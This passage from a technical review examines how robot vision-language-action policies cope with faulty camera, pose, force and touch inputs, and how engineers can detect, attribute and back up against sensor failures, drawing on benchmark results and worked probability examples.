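e_{k+1} = (I − ρR(θ))e_k

With ρ = 0.5 and a 25° rotation, each step leaves 59% of the error, compared with 50% without the rotation, so the hand takes a curved path but still reaches the target. Cui and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they note that X-VLA also differs from the other models in training data and chunk length.

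This advantage may be smaller on a real robot. The benchmark bends the path to the target but leaves the target in the right place. A real calibration error could put the target in the wrong place, and repeated correction would then bring the hand there. X-VLA was one of the weakest models when the scene camera moved, averaging 29.5%.

**Control rate.** Running the control loop at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz reduced average success to 15.3%. Cui and colleagues had predicted in writing that the effect would be mild. At 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to command much larger movements than they need. At 5 Hz, the arm completes about 64%, so it overshoots. In one replayed chunk, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm.

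A slower loop also leaves more time between images. At 5 Hz, OpenVLA-OFT achieved 10% of its normal success rate. Giving it four times as long to finish raised this to 21%, while restoring the usual time between images instead raised it to 80%. Extra time helped π0.5, which normally requests new images more often, much more, raising it from 50% to 80% of its normal success rate. Restoring the usual time between images still helped most, raising it to 89%.

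Cui and colleagues also tested delayed commands. A 400-millisecond delay reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, the largest effect they measured. They left delays out of the final benchmark because software can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before planning again. Waiting works in LIBERO, where objects stay still, but not for a part on a moving conveyor or a slipping glass.

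### Noise in the reported pose

Adding noise to the hand pose that the policy receives made almost no difference. Even the strongest noise, with standard deviations of 5 cm and 8°, changed the results of most models by four points or less.

| Model | Normal success | With the strongest pose noise |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 95.8% |
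| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| π0 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 77.7% |
| MolmoAct (never reads the pose) | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| NORA (never reads the pose) | 83.8% | 83.8% |

MolmoAct and NORA were unaffected because their software never passes the pose to the network. A ninth model, LingBot-VA, doesn't read the pose either, yet it scored 2.2 points higher with the noise. Cui and colleagues haven't found the reason, so they don't interpret differences that small.

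X-VLA lost 19.9 points because it works out its target positions from the reported pose. The first action of a rollout confirms this, since the first image is the same with and without noise. The strongest noise changed X-VLA's first action by 0.436 and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 0.023. A typical OpenVLA-OFT action measures 0.33 on the same scale.

In these tests, the controller that moves the arm still had the true pose, so the researchers reran OpenVLA-OFT on one set of tasks with the noise added to the controller's pose estimate instead.

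| Position noise | Noise only in the report to the policy | Noise inside the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 cm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 2 cm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

The policy can apparently locate the arm from its camera images, but the controller has no camera, so an error in the controller's pose estimate becomes an error in the movement. On a real robot, a faulty joint sensor would usually give wrong readings to both the policy and the controller. The small losses in the main test therefore understate the effect of sensor failure, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

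Random noise is also easier to tolerate than a constant error, because it changes direction from one reading to the next and partly averages out. π0 lost only four points with 5 cm of noise here, but it failed every attempt at Zhao and colleagues' pen task with a constant height error of 8 cm.

### Why did LIBERO-MOR find the opposite?

Pose noise was among the most damaging faults in Chen and colleagues' LIBERO-MOR benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT gives the clearest comparison because, judging by the file names, both teams used the same trained model.

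| | LIBERO-RIG | LIBERO-MOR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal success | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| With 1 cm of noise | 96.8% (2° of rotation) | 52.0% (5° of rotation) |
| With 5 cm of noise | 94.7% (8° of rotation) | 11.5% (15° of rotation) |
| Time limit | 220 steps on one set of tasks; scales with control rate | 220 steps on all tasks |
| Actions between images | 8 | 10 |

The amount of noise can't explain the gap. The model succeeded 94.7% of the time under LIBERO-RIG's strongest noise but 52.0% under LIBERO-MOR's mildest, even though the LIBERO-RIG noise was larger in both position and rotation.

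The time limit may contribute, since noise can slow a robot down until it runs out of steps. But π0.5 had the same 220 steps in all of LIBERO-MOR's tests, and it did far better with no proprioception than with the strongest pose noise. The longer gap between images could also make errors worse, but a change from eight actions to ten seems too small to explain a difference of more than 80 points.

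A more likely cause is the adapter, the software that connects each model to the simulator. In Cui and colleagues' first run of X-VLA, the adapter converted the model's target positions into relative movements, and success under normal conditions fell to between 1% and 57%, depending on the set of tasks. The team discarded that run as an integration error. In LIBERO-MOR, the adapter also has to fill ten steps from a model that predicts only eight actions at a time.

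The noise in LIBERO-MOR might also reach the controller, and the losses are about as large as the controller test above would suggest. However, Chen and colleagues describe the noise as a change to the policy's input. Noise reaching the controller also wouldn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT nearly always failed in LIBERO-MOR when zeros replaced its proprioception, while random or frozen pose reports didn't harm its performance in LIBERO-RIG.

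The cause of the disagreement is therefore not established. A simple next step would be to run NORA with LIBERO-MOR's pose noise. NORA does not take the pose as input, so if its success rate fell, the noise would have to be reaching the arm through something other than the model's input.

### Force sensors that drift

Neither benchmark includes touch or force, and physical sensors have problems that simulated ones usually lack. A simple model of a drifting force sensor is

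reading = g × true force + b

where b is the offset, or zero error, and g is the gain. *Compact Optical Single-axis Joint Torque Sensor Using Redundant Photo-Reflectors and Quadratic-Programming Calibration* (2026) notes that both can change with temperature, and that the sensor's own electronics and the nearby motor supply the heat. Small sensors warm up and cool down especially fast, as *Temperature Compensation Method of Six-Axis Force/Torque Sensor Using Gated Recurrent Unit* (2025) explains.

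An offset looks like a real contact. If b is 2 newtons, a hand in free air appears to be pressing on something with a force that is normal during a task. The usual remedy is taring: recording the reading when nothing touches the robot and subtracting it from later ones. *Multisensory Continual Learning* (2026) tares its finger sensors before every rollout. The ultrasound robot in *Contact-Aware Impedance Controller for Robot-Assisted Ultrasound Imaging* (2026) tares before every contact, which leaves less time for drift. It averages up to 600 readings from just before the contact and discards those from the last 400 milliseconds in case the probe was already touching the patient.

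Taring removes the offset but not an error in the gain. The tare can also become inaccurate when the hand turns. A 1 kg gripper weighs 9.8 newtons, so if the robot tares with its hand pointing straight down and then tilts it by 10°, about 1.7 newtons of the gripper's own weight appear as a sideways force. Good software subtracts the gripper's weight for each pose, but this works only if the stored weight is correct, and a new gripper or a longer cable changes the weight.

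### Worn and replaced touch sensors

Touch sensors wear out sooner than cameras because they work by being pressed and rubbed. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* lists several kinds of deterioration, including surface wear, peeling coatings, clouding and slow changes in the shape of the gel. These can invalidate a sensor's calibration without warning, and a new gel pad often needs calibration too.

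Drift in a sensor's resting reading can be a bigger problem than wear. *Tactus* (2026) tested three sensor gloves through more than 15 hours of forceful use and found no local damage, but the resting readings of two gloves had drifted. In *TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, the resistive FlexiTac pad gave consistent readings under pressure, but its resting reading drifted. *TacO* also found that more repeatable sensors didn't consistently make policies more successful.

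In *DexSkin* (2025), Wistreich, Shi and colleagues measured how replacing a touch sensor affects a trained policy. The sensor is a soft electronic skin that covers most of each finger. The robot had to turn a pen upright in its grip, then notice when a person turned it back and turn it upright again. It had no camera for this task, only touch and proprioception.

| Sensors | Turned the pen | Noticed the change and turned it again |
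|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Left and right swapped | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Left and right swapped, calibrated | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Replaced | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Replaced, calibrated | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Every sensor in these tests worked. To calibrate a new skin, the researchers put it in an airtight chamber, raised the pressure steadily and fitted a curve h to each sensing point, so that h(reading) = pressure. The software can then convert a new reading into what the old skin would have produced at the same pressure:

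x_old = h_old⁻¹(h_new(x_new))

This recovered most of the loss for the replaced skin. The smaller gain for the swapped skins, from 12 to 16, could be due to chance.

The team also tested DIGIT, a gel sensor with a camera inside. The policy turned the pen in all 20 attempts before the researchers swapped the sensor's two gels and in none afterward, because the gels look different on camera. When the researchers subtracted a picture of each gel without contact, the image version of taring, the policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts after a swap and 15 of 20 with new gels. The DIGIT policy never completed the second part of the task, even with its original gels.

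*AnySkin* (2024) found a similar problem with DIGIT. The signals from two units differed by about as much as the largest change in one unit's signal during plug insertion. The paper also shows that better manufacturing helps. Replacing the magnetic skin on ReSkin, an older sensor, cut a policy's performance by 43%, to the level of a camera-only policy. With AnySkin, the loss was 13%.

### Moving to a different type of sensor

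In *TactX*, Park, Bhadang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with one type of touch sensor and ran them with another, without retraining. They used a gel camera (Daimon), a magnetic sensor (eFlesh) and FlexiTac. To relate the three, they mounted a different sensor on each of a gripper's two fingers and recorded both while it grasped simple objects. They then trained encoders to turn the two readings of each grasp into nearly the same 16 numbers, which the policy used as its touch input.

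| Policy | Same sensor as in training | Different sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 62.7% | 27.5% |
| Cameras and TactX | 80.7% | 45.9% |

Park and colleagues report this as a rise from 27.5% to 45.9%. The first column, averaged here from their results for each task, shows that the policy that never reads touch also lost 35 points when the sensor changed. The researchers had made all three sensors black and similar in size, but the new fingertips may still have gripped differently or looked different to the cameras. TactX's advantage over cameras alone was about 18 points both before and after the change, so the shared numbers seem to have preserved the benefit of touch, but they couldn't prevent the rest of the drop. A simple signal for contact or no contact averaged about 25%, no better than cameras alone.

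Transfer success also depended on the direction. TactX succeeded 77% of the time when moved from FlexiTac to the gel camera, but only 23% when moved from the magnetic sensor to FlexiTac. Park and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on the magnetic sensor's 15 numbers never learns to use finer detail. But the camera-only policy also did worst in that direction, at 8%, so at least part of the difficulty is unrelated to touch data.

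The alternative is to train further on the new sensor. Yuan and colleagues did this for two types of sensor missing from the original training of FTP-1, a model that converts every sensor's readings into a common format. FTP-1 averaged 46.6% success with them, compared with 15.0% for π0.5, as 42号电波 (2026) reports in *新一轮触觉热，真正值得关注的不只是硬件*. On familiar types, FTP-1 averaged 62.5% and π0.5 averaged 45.3%. FTP-1 did have some related experience, because its original training data included a sensor that Yuan and colleagues consider similar to each new one. For example, they match a new sensor that produces images to the GelSight Mini, which also does.

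## How can engineers tell which input caused a failure?

A plug can jam beside its socket because a camera has moved, because a force sensor has drifted, or because the policy never learned to make small corrections. The jammed plug looks much the same each time. To find the cause, engineers have to change one input at a time and check whether the outcome changes:

1. Record every input channel, action and controller command on one clock.
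2. Find the moment when the failed rollout first departs from successful ones.
3. Replay the recorded inputs from that moment through the policy, replacing one channel.
4. Check whether the policy's action changes.
5. Repeat the rollout with the same change and see whether the robot now succeeds.

### Recording the failure and finding its start

The log should contain both the raw sensor readings and the processed values that reached the policy, because the software between them can introduce errors. It should also contain the controller's copy of each reading, since an error in the hand's pose can cause a serious failure in the controller even when the same error is harmless in the policy's input. Policies such as π0 start each action chunk from random noise, so engineers can't reproduce an action exactly unless they save that noise too.

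Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, recorded 18 contact tasks with three cameras at 30 images per second and a wrist force sensor at 120 readings per second, then aligned the data by timestamp. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) did the same with video and joint torques. Even with perfect timestamps, the faster sensor often registers a problem earlier. At the rates used in *MAIA*, a jam can appear in four force readings before the next image arrives, so its appearing there first doesn't mean that the force sensor caused the failure.

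Engineers should compare rollouts at the same stage of the task, not the same number of seconds after the start, because one attempt may reach the socket later than another. They also need several successful rollouts for comparison, since robots make mistakes in those too. If the robot usually recovers from a fumbled grasp, the fumble is a poor explanation for a failure ten seconds later. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected 1,500 simulated rollouts frame by frame and marked where the robot first clearly departed from the task and, if it recovered and succeeded, where it got back on track.

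### Replaying the moment with one input replaced

Let *x* be the suspect channel, *r* all the other recorded inputs and ε the saved starting noise. The replay measures

change = ‖π(x_good, r; ε) − π(x_failed, r; ε)‖

where x_good comes from a successful rollout at the same stage and in nearly the same arm position. Both runs must use the same ε, or the action may change only because the noise did. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MXI-ReTac*, take this precaution when they compare a policy's earlier plan with its revised one. Engineers should then repeat the comparison with other noise samples, in case the saved one happens to make the policy unusually sensitive or insensitive to the channel.

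If replacing a channel's reading changes the robot's action substantially, the policy uses that channel at that moment, but the channel didn't necessarily cause the failure. Suppose a turned camera leads the robot to press a plug against the casing, and the force sensor correctly registers the collision. Replacing the force reading with one from a smooth insertion changes the action, even though the error began earlier, with the camera.

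The replacement can also create a combination that never occurs in reality, such as the touch reading of a firm grasp with an image of an open gripper. The policy may then react to the contradiction. Engineers can help check for this by putting the suspect reading into a successful rollout. If it spoils the action there too, it is more likely to have caused the original failure.

Changing a robot's actions doesn't necessarily improve them. Xiao and colleagues varied how often their policy used touch to correct its movements. Correcting every two steps instead of every five raised the success rate for pulling out a key from 85% to 100%, but lowered it for inserting a tube from 90% to 80%.

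If replacing a channel's input in a replay doesn't change the robot's action, that channel may still have caused the failure. Its error may have affected the robot before the replayed moment, or another channel may contain the same error. For instance, when two cameras share a bent bracket, replacing one camera's image leaves the other wrong.

Engineers need new rollouts to tell whether replacing a suspect input prevents the failure. Recorded readings are of little use because they stop matching the scene as soon as the robot moves differently. In simulation, engineers can feed the policy correct live readings. On a real robot, they can recalibrate the camera or change the sensor, then compare repeated attempts before and after the repair. One success after a repair is weak evidence if the robot already succeeded 60% of the time with the fault. Replacing the input for only part of a rollout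 can show when the fault matters. GAP took a similar approach, swapping whole policies for part of a rollout.

The answer may hold for only one task. Xiao and colleagues changed the weight that a trained policy gave to touch and reran it from the same 40 starting scenes per task. With equal weights for vision and touch, the policy succeeded at 90% of tube insertions and 85% of can lifts. Doubling the weight on touch raised success on tube insertions to 97.5% but lowered it on can lifts to 72.5%. These differences are only three and five rollouts out of 40.

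### Dividing the blame between two faults

Replacing one channel at a time can mislead when two are faulty. Suppose that testers measure these success rates for a policy:

| | Good touch | Bad touch |
|---|---|---|
| Good vision | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bad vision | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Bad vision alone costs 0.3 and bad touch alone costs 0.1. If the effects were separate, both faults together would cost 0.4 and leave a success rate of 0.5. The measured rate is 0.1, so the interaction between the faults costs another 0.4:

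interaction = (0.9 − 0.1) − (0.9 − 0.6) − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4

The LIBERO-Plus test of paired faults multiplies the two relative robustness figures. That method would instead predict 0.9 × (0.6/0.9) × (0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.53 here, which would make the shortfall 0.43.

Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, divides the whole loss of 0.8 between the two inputs. Each input's share is the loss its fault adds, averaged over every order in which the faults could appear.

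| Order | Loss added by bad vision | Loss added by bad touch |
|---|---|---|
| Vision fails, then touch | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Touch fails, then vision | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two averages add up to 0.8. Each includes half of the interaction because the method always splits it equally, so engineers can't infer anything about how the robot works from the equal split.

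The gain from repairing the camera therefore depends on the state of touch, and can differ from vision's share of 0.5. Repairing vision raises success from 0.1 to 0.8 if touch is also bad, but adds only 0.3 if touch is good. The shares also ignore how often each fault occurs, so a camera fault that happens once a year may deserve less attention than a touch fault that happens every week. They also treat the faults as independent. If the camera fault causes off-centre grasps, which then produce the strange touch readings, repairing the camera would fix both problems.

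Suppose that each starting scene always gives the same result under the same conditions. Bad vision alone causes failure in 40% of scenes and bad touch alone in 20%, so at most 60% of scenes fail when only one input is bad. When both are bad, 90% fail. In at least 30% of scenes, the robot therefore fails only when both inputs are bad, and repairing either one would prevent the failure. There is no fact about which input was the cause in those scenes, so it is wrong to say that vision caused five eighths of the failures.

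Such estimates need a fair number of rollouts. With 50 independent rollouts in each of the four conditions, the interaction would be 0.4 plus or minus 0.21, and vision's share would be 0.5 plus or minus 0.11. With six channels, a full Shapley calculation needs 64 conditions, or 3,200 rollouts at 50 per condition.

### Failures during contact that need no new sensor

Sometimes the inputs are fine and the training causes the failure, as in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, a paper from Stanford University. The researchers used a Franka arm with a wrist force sensor and collected 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks. The operators could feel the contact forces through their controls.

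In a successful plug insertion, the force rises when the plug touches the socket, falls almost to zero as the pins enter, and rises sharply once the plug is fully in. Failed attempts showed two other patterns. When the plug was misaligned, the force built up and stayed high as the plug pressed against the rim. The researchers call this a precision failure. In other attempts, the plug entered correctly, but the robot stopped early and the final sharp rise never came. They call this a force failure because the policy didn't respond to the force information it needed.

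For precision failures, they changed only how training samples noise. In flow matching, π0.5 learns fine adjustments mainly when the noise level τ is low. Under the usual schedule, only about 9% of training samples have τ below 0.2. The new schedule draws a number z from a standard normal distribution and sets

τ = 1 / (1 + e^(1.5 − z))

which puts about 55% of samples below 0.2. It needs no extra data, sensors or parameters. On held-out plug demonstrations, it reduced the error in reconstructing movements under 5 mm by 5% to 13%.

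To address force failures, the researchers added force input to the part of the model that generates actions. The current reading rescales the signals in every layer, and the last two seconds of readings enter as extra tokens. Only moments with contact update the force encoders during training. The researchers call the combination of the new schedule and this force input FACT.

The team also rebuilt two earlier force-based models, ForceVLA and TA-VLA, on π0.5 and trained them on the same demonstrations. Each version attempted each task 40 times.

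| Task | π0.5 | TA-VLA | ForceVLA | New schedule only | FACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a plug | 30.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Insert a USB connector | 37.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Push a button until it locks | 12.5% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Erase a board | 100.0% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Insert a key | 15.0% | 15.0% | 42.5% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
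| Average | 39.0% | 37.5% | 40.5% | 56.0% | 66.0% |

ForceVLA had three more successes than plain π0.5 in 200 attempts. The new training schedule alone added 34 successes without force input, and FACT added another 20. A failure during contact therefore may not come from a missing sensor. An engineer who saw the plug pressing on the rim might have ordered a force sensor, but changing the training would have helped more.

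Erasing a board requires steady contact, but π0.5 succeeded every time without force input because the arm's low-level controller yields when it meets resistance. The few failures of the other versions came from poor visual alignment, which made the eraser miss part of the mark.

In the re-test, ForceVLA's design still helped with plug insertion when added to π0, the model it originally extended. It succeeded at 55% of insertions, compared with 32.5% for π0 alone, but did slightly worse than π0 on the key and the button. Adding the new schedule to the π0.5 version raised its success rate with the plug from 32.5% to 57.5% but lowered it with the key from 42.5% to 30%.

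The results also only partly support the division into precision and force failures. The new schedule helped most with the button, which the researchers class as a force task. They expected it to matter on the plug and USB tasks, but its gains were not statistically significant for either task alone. Results with another model, GR00T N1, fit the division better. The schedule alone raised plug insertion from 40% to 65% but did not improve key insertion, which was 15% before and 12.5% after. FACT raised key insertion to 35%.

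When the team retrained FACT with random noise in place of the force readings, its success rate fell from 60% to 5% with the key and from 75% to 17.5% with the button. These drops are larger than the benefit of force information, because the noise itself seems to have lowered success. The version with the new schedule and no force channel reached 37.5% with the key and 57.5% with the button. Compared with that version, force input raised success by 22.5 percentage points with the key and 17.5 with the button.

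### Detectors that read the policy's internal features

Frame-by-frame inspection is slow, so researchers have built detectors that automatically look for the start of a failure. A detector computes a failure score at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many recent detectors use the policy's internal features, the numbers its layers compute from the inputs.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built a detector that needs no examples of failure. It stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features over the training data, then measures how unusual the current features f are:

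score = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The detector gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that rarely varies. It also compares each action chunk with the unexecuted part of the previous one, because a policy that keeps changing its plan is often failing. In tests on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts each, the detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with the policy X-VLA and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. The score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, and a perfect score is 1.

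It can miss confident failures, such as stopping early or ignoring the instruction, because the features look familiar and the plan stays consistent. A policy that has learned to ignore its touch sensor could well fail this way.

A detector's threshold determines how many false alarms it raises. *SAFE* (2025) sets the threshold from the scores of successful rollouts. To limit false alarms to 5%, it finds a curve that about 95% of those rollouts stay below from start to finish. This limit holds only if later rollouts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it doesn't cover missed failures.

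Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set targets for false alarms and for failures caught in time. They ran 14 tests in simulation, each with some tasks held back as new. In four to seven of the 14, depending on the target, their method returned no threshold because it found none that met both targets. In the rest, it met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those cases and the detection target in 57% to 90%. A simpler method that limited only false alarms always gave a threshold, but on new tasks it stayed within its limit in at most 21% of cases.

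Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. If a share p of rollouts fail, and the detector flags a share T of the failures and a share F of the successes, then

P(failure | alarm) = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If a detector flags 80% of failed rollouts and 10% of successful ones, 89% of its alarms are real for a robot that fails half the time, but 47% are real for one that fails in 10% of rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues report that at least 58% to 71% of alarms would be real under their targets, but this also depends on how often the policy fails.

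### How well detectors work on new tasks

The scores in the next table use different measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of normal cases passed. AUROC is the probability that a failing moment scores higher than a normal one. The early-detection score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%.

| Detector | Measure | Score from guessing | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
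|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, tested by Qiao and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72.4% | 49.5% |
| MAIA | Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76.5% | 71.0% |
| FailureSpot, with π0 | AUROC | 50% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| FailureSpot, with OpenVLA | AUROC | 50% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, real robot | Early detection | 20% or less | 47.6% | 25.8% |

*SAFE* did no better than guessing on Qiao and colleagues' new tasks. The comparison favours MAIA because it had ten training examples of each new task and *SAFE* had none. Without those examples, MAIA's balanced accuracy was 61.5%.

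FailureSpot's high scores may not carry over to other tests. When Podolinsky and colleagues ran it on a different set of simulated tasks, its early-detection score on new tasks was 20.4%, about the same as guessing. Engineers should therefore measure a detector's false alarms on their own robot, and again when the tasks change.

### Detectors that use force, touch or sound

MAIA predicts the images and forces that the policy's planned actions will produce, then estimates whether something will go wrong in the next 50 steps. Without force data, balanced accuracy fell from 76.5% to 66.5% on familiar tasks and from 71.0% to 64.8% on new ones. Force data helped most in wiping and in moving objects along a fixed path, where a loss of contact or a jam may be hard to see.

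The detector gave a sustained warning before 46% of the problems on familiar tasks, typically about 0.9 seconds ahead. Qiao and colleagues also used it to choose among eight action chunks from π0.5, which raised the success rate from 52.6% to 61.5% over 540 real attempts. The success rate on insertion stayed at 63.3%, even though MAIA detected problems most accurately there. Perhaps all eight chunks were often poor, so choosing the best one didn't help.

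A simple force limit detects failures poorly because a plug meets strong resistance both when it goes in correctly and when it hits the casing. Jin and colleagues therefore combine the forces on both fingertips with the recent motion of the joints and gripper into a score, and confirm a failure only when that score stays high for some time. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) used signals such as force and torque, and reports an AUROC above 0.96 for failures in cabling and screwing, such as misaligned parts. Small errors remain difficult to detect, and in polishing the method reliably caught only severe failures.

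There is less evidence for sound. *RoboVAD* (2026) describes an earlier detector, FINO-Net, that combines colour images, depth and audio to detect and classify failures. *MicCheck* (2025) used a cheap clip-on microphone as an input to a policy, not to detect failures. The robot shook a bottle cap and used the sound to determine whether there was a screw inside. It sorted the cap correctly in 70% of attempts with a screw and 60% without. Some errors came from background or motor noise, which could also set off a sound-based failure detector.

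### Which sensor reveals a failure, and which caused it

A robot can record a failure as a success. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated two tasks and kept 500 attempts at each that the robot's own check had marked as successful. In the peg-insertion task, 159 of the 500 had actually failed. A detector using joint velocities caught 65% of the false successes in a test set and wrongly flagged 19% of the real ones, while one using the final camera image caught 94% and wrongly flagged 1%. In the other task, passing a cube from one arm to the other, a detector using joint data caught 97% of the false successes.

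Bedi warns that the joint-data results are too optimistic. They rely on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which the noise in a real sensor would hide.

The camera was the best way to detect the failed insertions, but it didn't cause them, because the scripted controller used the simulator's true object positions instead of a camera. No sensor was faulty, but Bedi had shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction.

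Automatic explanations also fail to identify which input caused a failure. The detector built by Podolinsky and colleagues predicts the likely type of failure from a list of ten, such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or a lack of progress. On new tasks with a real robot, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always guessing the most common type. Even a correct label would not identify the cause, since a turned camera, a worn touch pad and a wet glass can all lead to a failed grasp. Qiao and colleagues likewise note that MAIA anticipates problems without diagnosing their root causes. Engineers can use a detector to find the relevant part of a recording, but they still have to replace the inputs and rerun the task to find the cause.

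## When can one sensor make up for the loss of another?

An engineer who has traced failures to one sensor can replace it with a more reliable one or use another sensor as a backup. The backup works only if it provides the information the task needs, the policy has learned to act on it alone, and the robot can either detect the loss of the first sensor or tolerate it.

### How much a backup can help

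Suppose that a camera fails in 1% of runs and a touch sensor in 2%, independently of each other. If the task needs both, the share of runs with a problem is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

If either sensor is enough, a problem arises only when both fail:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%

Over 10,000 runs, the backup reduces the number of problems from 298 to 2.

Real backups are less than perfect. Let d be the chance that the robot recognises a loss in time, and r the chance that the policy can then finish the task with the remaining sensor. Exactly one sensor fails in 2.96% of runs. If every unrecognised loss ruins the task, the share of ruined runs is

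0.02% + 2.96% × (1 − d × r)

With d = 90% and r = 75%, this comes to 0.98%, which is a third of the rate without a backup but about 50 times the ideal rate. Perfect detection would lower it only to 0.76%, while a policy that could always manage with the remaining sensor would lower it to 0.32%.

### Sensors that fail together

Multiplying 1% by 2% is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that half of the camera's failures come from a loose cable that also disconnects the touch sensor. The camera still fails in 1% of runs and the touch sensor in 2%, but both fail in 0.51% of runs, about 25 times as often as before. Giving each sensor its own cable would lower that figure far more than improving the camera would.

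A shared power supply can cause the same problem, perhaps just when the motors draw the most current. A fault in a shared clock is harder to notice because both sensors keep working. Their readings carry the same timing error, so comparing them does not reveal the error. *GelSlim 5.0* (2026) trains its model to work with either vision or touch alone, but both inputs come from the same fingertip camera, so a dead camera would remove both.

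Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, model shared causes by giving each sensor i an on-off state zᵢ and each group j of sensors another, yⱼ, for something like a common power line. The sensor delivers data only when both are on:

xᵢ = zᵢ × yⱼ

They also derive an upper limit on the average performance lost to sensor failures. The limit depends on how often each sensor is down, but not on whether sensors fail together. It adds up a separate loss for each sensor, so it can't represent a backup, where performance suffers only when both sensors are lost. In the cable example, double failures became 25 times as common while each sensor's own failure rate stayed the same.

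In their simulated walking tests, sensors delivered data about 61% of the time, and nearly all outages affected whole groups of sensors. A transformer that received recent observations as well as the current one had the best median result on all four robots. Memory can therefore also act as a backup, but these outages were short. Each failed group had a 90% chance of recovering at every step, so a typical outage lasted about one step. A reading from just before a cable came loose would be much less useful ten seconds later.

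### Whether the other sensor has the information

Jin and colleagues measured how much of the information from two touch pads a wrist camera also provided. They trained a network to judge from either input whether the gripper was touching an object. It was right 99.9% of the time from touch and 92.7% from the camera. A guess based on how common contact was in the training data was right 81.4% of the time. The near-perfect score for touch is unsurprising because the labels came from the robot's sensor readings.

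The camera was much less informative about where the pads were being pressed. In a simple test that reconstructed the pattern of force, the average error was 0.156 using touch and 0.374 using the camera. Always guessing the task's average pattern gave an error of 0.485. A wrist camera could therefore often confirm that the robot is holding a plug, but it would be a poor guide to which edge of the plug is jammed.

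Whether one sensor can make up for the loss of another also depends on where the cameras are. Yang and colleagues suggest that a wrist camera may be why GPT-6 Astra gained so little from touch on OpenViTac.

### TacVLA with its front camera blocked

*TacVLA* tested touch as a backup on a real robot that had to free parts from four kinds of mechanical lock. The researchers covered the front camera but left the wrist camera working. They compared TacVLA with a version of π0.5 that they had trained further on the same tasks without touch.

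| Task | π0.5, normal | π0.5, camera blocked | TacVLA, normal | TacVLA, camera blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull off a tight shaft | 80% | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Press a clip and pull | 80% | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Twist and pull | 65% | 5% | 70% | 45% |
| Slide and pull | 30% | 35% | 75% | 70% |
| Average | 63.8% | 30.0% | 83.8% | 62.5% |

TacVLA succeeded about twice as often as π0.5 with the camera blocked, but it was already 20 percentage points ahead with the camera working. Blocking the camera lowered π0.5's success rate by about 34 points and TacVLA's by about 21. If the blocked tests used 20 rollouts per task, as the normal ones did, the 12.5-point difference between those drops is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The results are good evidence that TacVLA is the better policy when the camera is blocked, but much weaker evidence that touch reduced the drop in performance from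 losing the view.

A version of TacVLA with the same touch data but no contact gate averaged 71% in normal conditions. With the camera blocked, it scored about 25 points lower than TacVLA, so its score fell about as much as that of the policy with no touch sensor. To cope with a blocked camera, the policy needed both touch data and a good way of using it.

Another task required the robot to pick up an object inside a box, where the front camera couldn't see and the wrist camera had little light. TacVLA succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, the version without the gate in 8, and π0.5 in 2. Two diffusion policies also received touch data but learned the task without a pretrained model, and they succeeded once in 40 attempts between them.

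During this task, the researchers also had a person put the object back in the box as the robot lifted it out. TacVLA returned, found the object and grasped it again, while π0.5 did not recover. The paper gives no success counts for this test, so the result shows that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

### Training with inputs missing

The usual way to teach a policy to manage without a sensor is to hide inputs at random during training. Engineers call this masking or modality dropout. If mᵢ is 1 when input i is present and 0 when it is hidden, training minimises the average of

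‖π(m₁o₁, m₂o₂, …; m) − a‖²

over the demonstrations and over random choices of m. Masking also counters modality imbalance, because the network has to learn from the other inputs whenever the easy one is hidden.

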